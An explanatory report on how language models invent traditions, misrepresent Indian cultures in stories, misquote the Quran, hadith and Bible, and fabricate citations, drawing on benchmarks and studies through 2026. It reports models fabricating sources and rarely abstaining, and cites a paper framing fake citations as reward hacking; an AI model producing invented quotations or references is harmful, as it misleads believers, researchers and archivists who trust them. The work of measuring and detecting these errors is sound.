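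Shanahan and colleagues note that fractures, echoes, mirrors and glyphs often come up when people discuss spiritual matters with language models, and that these metaphors are common in the occult and New Age writing the models learned from. This shared training material is a simpler explanation for the recurring imagery than the one believers gave, which was that one being was speaking through many chatbots. Users who shared prompts would also have made the conversations more alike.

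The Xeno Sutra, which contains much of this imagery, came from a conversation in which Shanahan invited the model to play a conscious being. Someone who made the same requests sincerely might have received almost the same poem. Shanahan knew it was role-play, but a user who drifts into such a conversation over several weeks may never reach a point where the fiction clearly begins. The exemption for performative speech depends on both sides knowing it applies, so a model has to notice when the user has stopped treating the story as a story.

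OpenAI's rules now address part of this. The October 2025 Model Spec added guidance on delusions, with the example of a user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts. The model should respond with empathy but without confirming the belief. Under another rule, the model should not confidently claim to be conscious, so a persona that announces its own awakening would break that rule. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

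Religious belief is not a delusion, and a model should not treat it as one. People have long looked for guidance by opening a Bible at random or tossing coins to consult the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination. Someone might accept that a chatbot has just made up a verse and still believe that God meant them to read it. Historical evidence could not refute that belief, and the model need not try. But the model should not claim to be God's messenger or say that the verse is ancient.

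### Cultural errors in models' stories

Nobody can check a Crustafarian prayer against an older version. Readers of a fictional story about a wedding in Chennai, however, may assume that the customs in it are real.

For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked six models for stories set in particular Indian cities, towns and villages. The stories were in English and 13 Indian languages, and the readers were 108 people from 71 regions. Each person read five stories that matched their own background and marked anything that misrepresented it. Of the 540 stories, 88% had at least one problem, and the stories averaged 5.42 problems each.

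In earlier work for the project, readers found similar faults in stories by GPT-4. One story included a market in Guntur that doesn't exist. In another, a woman visits a temple in Kerala and meets its priest, Father Thomas, whose name suggests a Christian priest. A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. An outsider would probably find this misuse of a real ornament harder to spot than the invented market.

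The 88% figure includes spelling mistakes, clichés and plot holes as well as false customs, and only one person read each story. The English stories averaged 0.8 outright cultural inaccuracies each. Stories in the Indian languages with the least training text had about four times as many problems in total as those in English, but most of the additional problems were language errors.

Bhagat and colleagues then turned the errors into 1,683 direct questions, such as where in Manipur a certain statue stands. The models answered 76.9% correctly in English but only 59.8% in Indian languages. Even on English questions based on its own mistakes, GPT-4.1 was right 75.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models often have the knowledge but fail to apply it when writing stories.

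That is plausible for English, although a direct question also contains a hint that a request for a story lacks. When asked which of three dishes people don't usually serve at a wedding, a model can infer that one of them is out of place. A story also offers many more chances for error. Gemini 2.5 Pro included about 87 culturally specific items in each story and misrepresented 4.5% of them, or about four per story. Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story, partly because it mentioned far fewer such items. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

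Stories can also misrepresent a tradition by making it too much like others. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, compared models' versions of three very different traditions: the epic of Pabuji, a hero who protects cattle in the deserts of Rajasthan; Sangam poetry, the classical Tamil verse of love and war; and Bengali folk tales. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short pieces. A program turned each one, along with genuine passages in English translation, into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. Rathore then calculated how alike the vectors were, using cosine similarity:

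similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The models' pieces were closer to their own tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so the models could tell the traditions apart. But the average pieces for different traditions also resembled one another, scoring 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore calls this partial homogenisation, and it may well be, but the paper doesn't report how similar the genuine texts are to one another, so it is hard to say whether 0.66 is high. Some resemblance would be normal for short stories from the same country.

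Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali made the results less faithful. For the Bengali tales, similarity to the genuine texts fell from 0.67 to 0.39. The method may explain part of the difference, because Rathore used a program trained mainly on English to compare text in an Indian language with English translations.

A much larger study that Rathore describes supports the general idea. Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Whatever the nationality, nearly all the stories had the same plot, in which the main character settles a minor dispute by reconnecting with the community and its traditions.

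### How "an old Celtic blessing" loses its label

A short poem contains even fewer signs that it is fiction than a story does. The following steps are hypothetical, but each is ordinary.

1. A woman planning her wedding asks a chatbot for an old Celtic blessing. She may want a real historical text or just something that sounds like one.
2. The model composes eight lines about hearths, hills and running water. It has taken the request in the second sense without saying so.
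3. It puts "An Old Celtic Blessing" at the top. In her request these words described what she wanted, but as a title they are a claim about the poem's age.
4. She copies the title and the poem into the order of service. Her request stays in the chat.
5. A guest posts a photograph of the page and calls the poem a traditional Irish blessing.
6. A stranger finds the post and reads the poem at a funeral. Another model could later find it there too.

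Nobody in this chain has lied, but by the fifth step the poem is an invented tradition.

People credited new writing to old traditions before chatbots existed. Choirs around the world sing "Deep peace of the running wave to you" in John Rutter's *A Gaelic Blessing* (1978), which credits the words to "an old Gaelic rune". They appear to come from a story by William Sharp, a Scottish writer who published in the 1890s under the name Fiona Macleod. Anyone who doubts the credit can check Sharp's book, which is still in libraries, but there is no such source for the bride's poem.

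The model could have prevented the problem at the second step, for example by offering an attested text. Alexander Carmichael collected Gaelic prayers and blessings in the Scottish Highlands and islands and began publishing them in 1900 as *Carmina Gadelica*. Scholars dispute how much he polished them, but a model that can quote one accurately could give it with his name and the date.

If the model writes its own blessing, it should tell the user. It might say, "I wrote this for you in the style of the Gaelic prayers that Alexander Carmichael collected. It isn't an old text, but I can look for one if you'd prefer." It should also choose a title such as "A Wedding Blessing in the Celtic Style", because people copy the title with the text and omit the explanation.

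The model could instead ask first which kind of blessing she wants. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, and the model should ask about him first because a generic card would be little use. In another, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that assumption in its answer. The blessing is more like the Rochester question, because the bride can read the poem, see the note and ask for something else.

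If she is about to tell a hundred guests that the poem is ancient, she would probably want to know that it isn't, even if she doesn't otherwise care how old it is. Two sentences would be enough to tell her, without a tiresome lecture on Celtic history. By OpenAI's own standard, leaving this out would mislead her, because the information would materially change what she understands. If she had asked for a new blessing in a Celtic style, she would already know it wasn't ancient, and only the title would need care.

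A note in the chat doesn't help when the user never sees the chat. A greeting card company might have its software request a blessing from a model and print whatever comes back. Under the Model Spec, models should return exactly what such software asks for, with no surrounding text. The company would then have to make sure that the card doesn't call the blessing old.

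## Fabricated quotations of scripture

A quotation from scripture, unlike a newly written Celtic blessing, can usually be compared with an original, so researchers can count how often models get the words wrong. Their findings range from fabrication being "rare" to one model misquoting more than 95% of the verses it cited. Much of that gap comes from differences in what they counted as a mistake.

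A fabricated quotation credits a text or person with words that are not in the source. It may differ from the original by a single verb or be an entirely invented verse.

### Four kinds of misquotation

In a small public test from 2024, eleven models had to quote Obadiah 1:16 from the New International Version (NIV), a popular modern English Bible. Obadiah, the shortest book of the Old Testament, is rarely quoted. Three models got the verse exactly right. Of the other eight, six changed the wording, one gave the previous verse and one made up a verse. The table also lists a fourth type of error, which none of the models made.

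| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wording | The verse is real and the reference is right, but some of the words are not | "you have drunk" instead of "you drank" |
| Wrong reference | The words are real but come from somewhere else | Obadiah 1:15 given as 1:16 |
| Paraphrase presented as quotation | The sense is right but the sentence is the model's own | A model's summary of the verse in quotation marks |
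| Nonexistent verse | The text contains no such verse | "The people of the city of Tahpanhes will be destroyed" |

The invented verse came from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the test. Like the book that ChatGPT attributed to Harold Coward, it contains real elements. Tahpanhes was an Egyptian city that Jeremiah and Ezekiel mention, but Obadiah prophesied against Edom.

Altered wording shades into paraphrase, and a simple formula can measure how far a quotation has drifted. Speech-recognition researchers call it the word error rate:

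WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words replaced, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number of words in the original. Writing "you have drunk" for "you drank" replaces one word and adds another. The NIV verse has 28 words, so the rate is 2/28, or about 7%. A loose paraphrase would have a far higher rate, and an invented verse has a high rate when compared with any verse in the book.

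The formula does not account for meaning, however. In 1631 the royal printers in London left "not" out of a commandment, so their Bible read "Thou shalt commit adultery". Dropping "not" from a forty-word verse would give an error rate of only 2.5%, lower than many harmless slips would give.

Believers also differ over how much exact wording matters. Muslims generally hold that the Arabic words of the Quran are God's own, so changing a word is serious even if the meaning stays the same. Most Christians read the Bible in translation, and many accept free paraphrases that are labeled as such.

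A wrong reference is easier to correct, because a reader can search for the words, but it can still mislead. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) describes an answer in which Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, attributed a prayer to the prophet Hud. The prayer is in the Quran, at 7:89, but the speaker is the prophet Shu'ayb.

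Some references count as errors only because they differ from the answer key. When asked which verse makes fasting obligatory, Fanar gave Quran 2:185, which requires anyone present in the month of Ramadan to fast. The key had 2:183, which states the obligation more explicitly. Ziani accepts that both answers are defensible.

Small models seem poor at locating verses. In *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge*, a version of Fanar named the right verse on its first attempt only 15.6% of the time. It answered 41% of multiple-choice questions on the Quran correctly, but a guess is much more likely to be right on those.

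### Checking a quotation against a fixed canon

The Quran has 114 chapters and, by the most common count, 6,236 verses, so a program can compare a quotation with all of them almost instantly. It looks first for an exact match, then for one that ignores punctuation and spelling, and then for the nearest verse. If even the nearest verse is not similar to the quotation, the quoted verse does not exist.

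If a quoted verse can't be found in the Quran, that is nearly conclusive evidence that it was fabricated, since a verse of the Quran is by definition part of the text. The lack of a source is much weaker evidence that a claim about druids was invented.

Hadith quotations are harder to check because many reports appear only outside the six collections that Sunni Muslims treat as the most authoritative. Narrators also often passed on the sense of a saying in their own words, so a quotation that differs from al-Bukhari's wording may match another collection exactly.

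The Bible's many translations cause a similar problem. In the Obadiah test, GPT-4o mini mostly followed the NIV but wrote that the nations will "drink and swallow", a phrase from the English Standard Version. The result matches neither translation, although nearly every phrase in it is close to a published one. A checker who doesn't know which version the model was quoting could mistake a correct quotation from one Bible for a garbled quotation from another.

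Numbering varies too. "The Lord is my shepherd" opens Psalm 23 in Hebrew and most English Bibles but Psalm 22 in Greek and Latin ones, so if a model cites Psalm 22, the number may come from an older Catholic edition.

Manuscripts can differ even on whether a verse exists. In the King James Version, John 5:4 describes an angel stirring the water of a healing pool. The earliest manuscripts lack this verse, so the NIV moves it to a footnote and skips from verse 3 to verse 5. The Quran's accepted readings also differ in small ways. In the first chapter, most printed copies call God the "owner" of the Day of Judgment, while the reading common in Morocco and Algeria has "king". The two Arabic words differ by one long vowel.

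Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist texts pose the same difficulties, often on a larger scale:

- The Mishnah teaches that whoever saves a single life has saved a whole world. Many printed editions say "a single life of Israel", but important early manuscripts leave out "of Israel". A model could quote either version accurately, and the two have quite different moral implications.
- Scholars in Pune compared hundreds of manuscripts of the Mahabharata, the longer of India's two great Sanskrit epics, and published a critical edition between 1933 and 1966. It moves the popular story that the god Ganesha wrote the epic down from dictation to an appendix. By contrast, the Bhagavad Gita, which forms part of the same epic, has a fairly stable text of about 700 verses.
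- Buddhists have several large canons, in Pali, Chinese and Tibetan, with different contents. Many websites quote the Buddha as saying that holding on to anger is like grasping a hot coal to throw at someone else. The nearest known source is a comparison by Buddhaghosa, a commentator who lived about nine centuries after him.

A model that attributes the saying about anger and a hot coal to the Buddha is repeating a human mistake, as with the story about the orange on the Seder plate. But a program that only checks whether a quotation appears in the canon could not distinguish this mistake from a confabulation.

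### IslamicEval 2025

Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) counted misquotations in detail in *IslamicEval 2025*, a paper on a competition for programs that find and correct false quotations in Arabic text. To get realistic mistakes, the organisers gave each of six models 251 questions and told them to cite evidence from the Quran and hadith. This produced 1,506 question-model pairs, although one model left five questions unanswered.

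Experts in Arabic and Islamic studies then highlighted every passage that a model presented as a verse or hadith. They compared the hadiths with the six main Sunni collections and marked each passage correct or incorrect. If a passage was incorrect, they supplied what seemed to be the corresponding real text, or wrote "wrong" if they could find none.

| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
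|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| The same model with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

Llama got 38 of 797 verses and three of 564 hadiths right. ALLaM, which Saudi developers built for Arabic, did far better, but it produced 442 faulty quotations in 251 answers, or nearly two per answer.

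These models were all small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models behind the main chatbots are much larger. The results provide a lot of evidence about cheap models that a developer might put in a religious app, but little about the best models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026.

Retrieval, which fetches passages from a stored collection for the model to use, raised the fine-tuned Gemma's accuracy on verses from 65% to 82%. But the model also quoted three times as many verses, so the number of faulty ones rose from 190 to 294. Faulty hadiths fell from 230 to 172. Overall, the model produced slightly more faulty quotations and many more correct ones.

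The marking was strict, so Llama's 4.8% doesn't mean that it invented the other 95%. The experts marked a quotation incorrect if it had a single wrong word or vowel mark, but not if it left the vowel marks out. They also counted an incomplete verse as an error, even though writers often quote only the relevant half of a long verse. They did not check chapter and verse numbers.

The competition's correction task gives a better idea of how much was invented. Programs received faulty quotations and had to supply the correct text or report that none existed. Mubarak and colleagues note that a program that labelled every error uncorrectable would have scored 67.5%. The experts had therefore found no genuine text behind about two-thirds of the errors in the 104 answers set aside for this task.

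The best correction program scored 68.2%. The percentages are consistent with a total of 308 errors, of which this program handled 210 correctly. Giving up on every error would have been the correct response to 208 of them. The only other team to enter scored 66.6%, slightly worse than giving up every time.

Finding bad quotations was much easier than repairing them, because repair requires identifying which verse, if any, the model was misquoting. The best program for locating quotations scored 90.1% on a measure that balances missed passages against false alarms. Another program correctly classified 89.8% of quotations as accurate or inaccurate, compared with the 70% it would have scored by calling them all accurate.

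Ziani noticed a similar gap in 2026 with a newer model trained to detect false answers. The model correctly rejected the claim that Anas ibn Malik was the last of Muhammad's companions to die, but then chose him when it had to pick the true answer from six options.

All six models quoted the Quran more accurately than hadith. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the Quran's smaller size and more standardised text. If they are right, models should also make more mistakes with the Talmud or the full Mahabharata than with the Bhagavad Gita. IslamicEval did not test this, since it covered only Islamic texts in Arabic. How often a text appears online probably matters too.

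### Questions about Islamic law

Larger models also make mistakes when a question depends on the exact contents of a book. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) has 718 questions based on 38 legal texts, which cover about 1,200 years and seven schools of Islamic law. Nine models answered them without searching the web. OpenAI's o3 model graded the answers, and two specialists in Islamic law checked a sample of 140.

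GPT-5 did best, with 67.7% of its answers fully correct and a hallucination rate of 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 19.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, which also did badly in IslamicEval, got 31% right and hallucinated in 57% of its answers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Elmahjub and colleagues counted every completely wrong answer as a hallucination, along with partly correct answers that contained invented details, so a hallucination in their study is not necessarily an invented quotation. A model that dated a book to the wrong century would be hallucinating by this definition, although most people would call that a mistake.

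The results for separate tasks are more informative about quotation. GPT-5 correctly explained the reasoning behind a ruling 78% of the time, but correctly listed the conditions a particular jurist set for a contract only 47% of the time. It did equally poorly at identifying whether an author had cited another jurist, and whom. General legal principles appear in many books in many wordings, so a model can give them in its own words. An exact list may appear in only a few places, and a model that can't recall it may still produce a plausible one.

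The researchers also wrote 51 questions with false premises. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The source gives six, but Llama 4 Maverick added conditions to reach eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted four of the 51 false premises when the prompt included worked examples, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 44.

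A request for "the verse where the Quran says" something it never says also has a false premise. The best models' results on false-premise questions are encouraging, though most of the questions were about a book's author, school or date rather than its wording.

### Missing references in everyday answers

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, July 2026) gave a milder picture of ordinary chatbot use. The researchers had people in Australia and Britain ask chatbots of their choice everyday questions about Islam. Participants used six services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers had written 50 questions but based their conclusions on the 25 with complete responses.

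The most common fault was an incomplete reference. The chatbots often attributed a hadith to Sahih al-Bukhari or Sahih Muslim, two of the six main collections, without giving its number. They also referred to "scholars" without naming any. Akbar and colleagues describe missing hadith numbers as "common" and possible hallucinated citations as "rare".

A missing reference makes the four kinds of misquotation harder to catch, though it isn't one of them, since the words may be perfect. "Reported in Sahih Muslim" leaves the reader to search a collection of several thousand hadiths. A search tool can still find the passage if the wording is accurate, but it may miss a paraphrase or a translation.

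This evidence is weaker than the figures from IslamicEval. The study gives no counts for "common" or "rare", so readers can't calculate a rate. Its category for rare hallucinations covers references that looked authentic but were too vague to trace, so they are not proven inventions. The list of faults has no entry for altered wording, so a hadith with three changed words might have passed unnoticed. The paper is also careless in places, crediting the top score on another benchmark to Gemini 3 Flash on one page and to Gemini 2.0 Flash on another.

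Still, it is quite possible that both this study and IslamicEval are right, because they tested different things.

| Study | What the models had to do | What counted against them |
|---|---|---|
| Mubarak and colleagues | Support answers with verses and hadiths, in Arabic | Any altered or incomplete quotation, but not wrong verse numbers |
| Elmahjub and colleagues | Recall and apply the contents of 38 legal texts | Any missing or changed core element of the expected answer |
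| Akbar and colleagues | Answer everyday questions about Islam | Missing or vague references, unnamed scholars and overconfident rulings |

The choice of questions matters as much as the marking. One of Akbar and colleagues' questions asked for a hadith about intentions. The obvious answer is the first hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, one of the most quoted sentences in Islam. It appears so often in training data that a model is unlikely to invent anything. Elmahjub and colleagues preferred texts that are discussed less online, which models were less likely to have memorised.

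The participants in Australia and Britain used commercial chatbots. Most of these were much larger than any model in IslamicEval, and some looked up web pages while answering. When the researchers asked the same question on two phones, the answers were similar, but one drew mainly on established Islamic websites and the other partly on social media and forums.

So a popular chatbot will probably quote a famous hadith correctly but omit its number, while a small model that has to produce evidence on any topic may well invent some. The studies don't establish how often the best current models misquote little-known hadiths, where readers are least likely to notice an error.

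### How accurately models quote the Bible

The best-known figures on how often language models misquote the Bible come from Bobby Gruenewald, founder and chief executive of YouVersion, a Bible app that reports more than a billion downloads. In an interview published by Christian Today as *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*, he said that even the best model, working with the most popular translations, "misquotes Scripture at least 15% of the time", and that some models do so as much as 60% of the time.

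Gruenewald did not name the models or describe the verses, prompts or scoring, so nobody outside YouVersion can reproduce the figures. He considers every word and punctuation mark in a translation meaningful, so some of the errors may involve only commas or small changes of wording.

Under such a standard, a very small error rate per word is enough to produce figures like his. If a model gets each word right with probability q, and errors are independent, the chance that it quotes a verse of n words perfectly is:

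P(perfect) = qⁿ

For a 25-word verse, a 15% misquotation rate corresponds to a per-word accuracy q of about 0.9935, or roughly one wrong word in 150. A 60% rate corresponds to about one wrong word in 28. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that starts on the wrong translation tends to continue with it. But a model can misquote 15% of verses and still get more than 99% of the words right.

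The 2024 test that included Obadiah had five questions requiring exact text and one about where a verse comes from. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, the large models of the day, answered all six correctly. Ten of the eleven models reproduced all of Romans 6 from the King James Version, and ten quoted John 3:16 correctly from the NIV. Llama 3.3 70B got John 3:16 wrong by writing "one and only begotten Son", which combines the NIV's phrase with the King James Version's. Llama 3.1 8B failed four of the five exact-text questions.

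Five passages are too few to refute Gruenewald's figures, although these results look much better. A model that misquotes 15% of verses would still have a 44% chance of getting all five right (0.85⁵). Three of the passages also came from the King James Version, which is out of copyright in most countries and appears in full on many websites, so models have had more opportunity to memorise it than recent translations. The test does support Gruenewald on one point, since the gap between the best and worst models was very wide.

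Large models may therefore be reliable on famous passages and the King James Version but less so on obscure verses in modern translations. A test of a few thousand randomly chosen verses in several translations, scoring punctuation, wording and invented verses separately, would show whether this is true. *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?*, a German article of November 2026, reports that YouVersion is working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for biblical quotation, which may include such a test.

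Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026) summarises an interview in which Gruenewald repeated his concerns. He fears that without safeguards, chatbots could undo the work of Bible translators for a generation. He worries less about any single error than about many small ones that readers copy and pass on. That is plausible, given what happened to the Easter hare, but a Bible verse is easier to check than folklore because anyone who doubts it can open a printed copy.

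Some invented verses are so odd that readers hardly need to check them. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) repeats an example from Jeremy Hodes of *Evangelical Missions Quarterly*, in which ChatGPT produced a "John 5:5" that begins "We know that we shall behold a Mocker of Defamers". The real verse introduces a man who had been ill for thirty-eight years. The article also cites Deuteronomy 4:2, which forbids adding to God's word. A misquotation that sounds biblical is more dangerous because readers have no reason to look it up.

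*Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (Creighton, 2026) reports on a study that put six questions to secular and Christian chatbots and found a broadly conservative Evangelical bias. The researchers graded the answers on matters such as the author's intent and application to life, so a chatbot could do well on those criteria while misquoting a verse.

YouVersion built a prototype chatbot several years ago but did not trust it enough to release it. According to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), the app does use AI for search, so a grieving person can describe their situation and receive suitable passages. The AI only chooses the verses, and the app takes their wording directly from the biblical text.

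## Fabricated citations and how they enter the record

A fabricated citation is a reference to a book, article or document that does not exist. It is particularly misleading in questions about tradition, because it makes a claim found in no source look documented. A doubtful citation is also harder to check than a doubtful Bible verse, which anyone can look up in a printed copy, because no single list contains every work that a chatbot might cite.

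### What a fabricated citation contains

Much of a fabricated citation is usually real. Citations have repeatedly credited two real education researchers, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, with a nonexistent paper called "Education Governance and Datafication". According to Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. A model that has just named two people who study data in education is likely to put "datafication" in the title, whether or not they wrote that paper.

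Models also combine real titles into false citations. *What has ChatGPT read?* (2023), a study of archaeological references, describes a citation to a nonexistent chapter called "The Annales School and Archaeology" in the proceedings of a conference on Roman archaeology. The proceedings and a book with the chapter's title both exist.

An invented reference can also include a working DOI, the permanent code that leads to a publication online. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) checked the DOIs that GPT-4o gave for 33 invented references. Of these, 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 led nowhere. A working DOI therefore doesn't show that a reference is real unless the title it leads to matches the one cited.

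Book chapters seem to be a particular weakness. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that 70% of the chapters ChatGPT cited did not exist, and sometimes the book didn't either. The sample was only 33 chapters, but historians and folklorists publish much of their work in edited books, so the problem could be worse in those fields than overall rates suggest.

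### Why an archival reference is harder to disprove

A librarian can usually rule out an invented article by opening the journal issue and finding something else on those pages. An invented archival document is harder to rule out, because a real one often exists in a single copy and may not be listed in the catalogue. Archives commonly catalogue whole boxes or files rather than each letter.

An argument from silence is stronger when a search would probably have found the source if it existed. Suppose a reference has an even chance of being genuine before anyone looks for it. If a search would find a real article 99% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 1%. If a search would find a real letter only 60% of the time, there is still about a 29% chance that the letter exists.

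The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which keeps its own archives, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and platforms that never existed. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of these inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The ICRC adds that when a document can't be found, the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented it, so its absence does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. Researchers may need to trace a reference's history to find out whether it is genuine.

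The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. That estimate depends on how well staff recognise a chatbot's writing, and only some of these questions contain invented citations. Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library plans to ask people whether a source came from AI and to limit the time it spends on verification. That is understandable, though a researcher with an obscure but genuine reference may get less help.

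Proving that a cited work doesn't exist can also be difficult, at least for software. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references, so more than half its warnings were wrong. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms (20) but missed 15 of the faulty references. The tools misread PDFs and relied on databases with gaps. Ordinary bibliographies contain a much smaller share of faulty references than this test did, so an even larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

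### Can a chatbot report that it has found nothing?

The ICRC also claims that generative AI tools "always produce an answer" and "cannot indicate that no information exists". This warning is useful for the public but too strong.

Even in 2023, ChatGPT sometimes warned that its references might not be real. Walters and Wilder found one bibliography with a note that its entries were "not meant to represent actual sources", and *What has ChatGPT read?* describes a list of 50 references with a warning that some "might be fictional". These notes were little use because they didn't identify which references were false. Newer models can do better. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on nearly all the pairs of Mongol-era names that it had too little evidence to match.

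The claim that models cannot abstain is closer to the truth for smaller models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models, which anyone can download, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation, but the models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. Naboulsi contrasts this with a study of leading 2026 models on science problems, in which new prompts raised abstention from 0% to 27.3%. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the second result shows that some models can abstain.

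The wording of a request also strongly affects fabrication. Naboulsi found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in their base models. Across fifteen versions, the effect differed by 41.5 percentage points between the two groups. Answer length did not explain this difference, because asking for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect.

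Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions without requesting sources. Their 3,030 answers contained no formal citations, real or invented. A user can therefore avoid most fabricated citations by not asking for any, but then has no sources to check.

A chatbot cannot establish that a document does not exist unless it can search the archive, and Falls's staff struggle to do so even with access to the shelves. It can say that it knows of no such document and suggest which archive to ask.

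### Measured rates from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, including the original purpose of Stonehenge and the origins of the idea of purgatory. They then searched for all 636 works that the papers cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantial error, such as the wrong year. People still quote these outdated figures as if they described current chatbots.

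In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on three mental disorders. Of the 176 references it gave, 35 (19.9%) did not exist. The rate was much higher for the two less-studied disorders.

| Disorder | Invented in a general review | Invented in a specialised review | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
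| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

With one review in each category, a single bad answer could have changed the results, and narrower questions did not always produce worse references. The paper's abstract also gives the share of fabricated or inaccurate references as nearly two-thirds, but its counts give 56%. Still, the difference between depression and the other two disorders is large, and it is what one would expect if a model is less reliable on subjects where it was trained on less text. If the same holds outside medicine, references on a village rite should be less reliable than references on Easter.

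In a study published in March 2026, Naser tested ten models, most of them small or cheap, without web search. The share of citations that matched no work in three large databases ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rates of fabrication are somewhat lower, because a further check found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones.

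Naser also found that a work cited by at least three of the models existed 95.6% of the time. Checking whether models cite the same work is therefore useful for well-known works. It is less useful for a thinly recorded tradition, where the real sources are obscure and the models may not cite any of the same ones. The models also learn from much of the same text, so their citations are not independent, and fabricated works such as "Education Governance and Datafication" do recur.

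Web search helps, but the results vary a lot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked web addresses instead of bibliographic references, and counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. Three medical studies from 2026 checked references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used orthopaedic guidelines, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* covered cardiology, and *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* covered an operation performed on children.

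| System | What the researchers checked | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with web search | 7,839 web addresses | 4.8% |
| Two deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports | 15,430 web addresses | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT-5, default version | 2,736 orthopaedic references | 7.1% |
| Several literature-search tools, including ChatGPT-5 | Cardiology lists of up to ten references | None |
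| ChatGPT-5 | Longer cardiology lists | 17% |
| OpenEvidence, a medical search tool | 47 references on the operation | None |
| DeepSeek | 39 references on the operation | 33% |

The cardiology results suggest why the rates differ so much. All ten of ChatGPT-5's invented references came after the eleventh item on a list, and nine were on an emerging topic. The model may have run out of real works to list. The same could happen when someone asks for twenty sources on a custom that only three scholars have described.

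Deep-research agents did worse on average mainly because of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which invented 13.3% of its web addresses, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's agent. In a separate test of three models on questions from 32 fields, theology had the highest share of dead links, at 11.4%, and business the lowest, at 5.4%. Dead links include real pages that have since disappeared, so the difference doesn't prove that models invent more addresses in theology. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool for checking links, dead links fell below 1%, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses. No similar tool could confirm that an archive box contains a particular letter.

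None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. They also measure only whether a source exists, which is a low standard. *The Origins and Veracity of References ‘Cited’ by Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Spennemann, 2025) found that every genuine archaeological reference from ChatGPT and DeepSeek also appeared on Wikipedia. The study could not show that the models had learned from the full text of any of them. A model may therefore cite a real work without having been trained on its text, and a reader still has to open the work to see whether it supports the claim.

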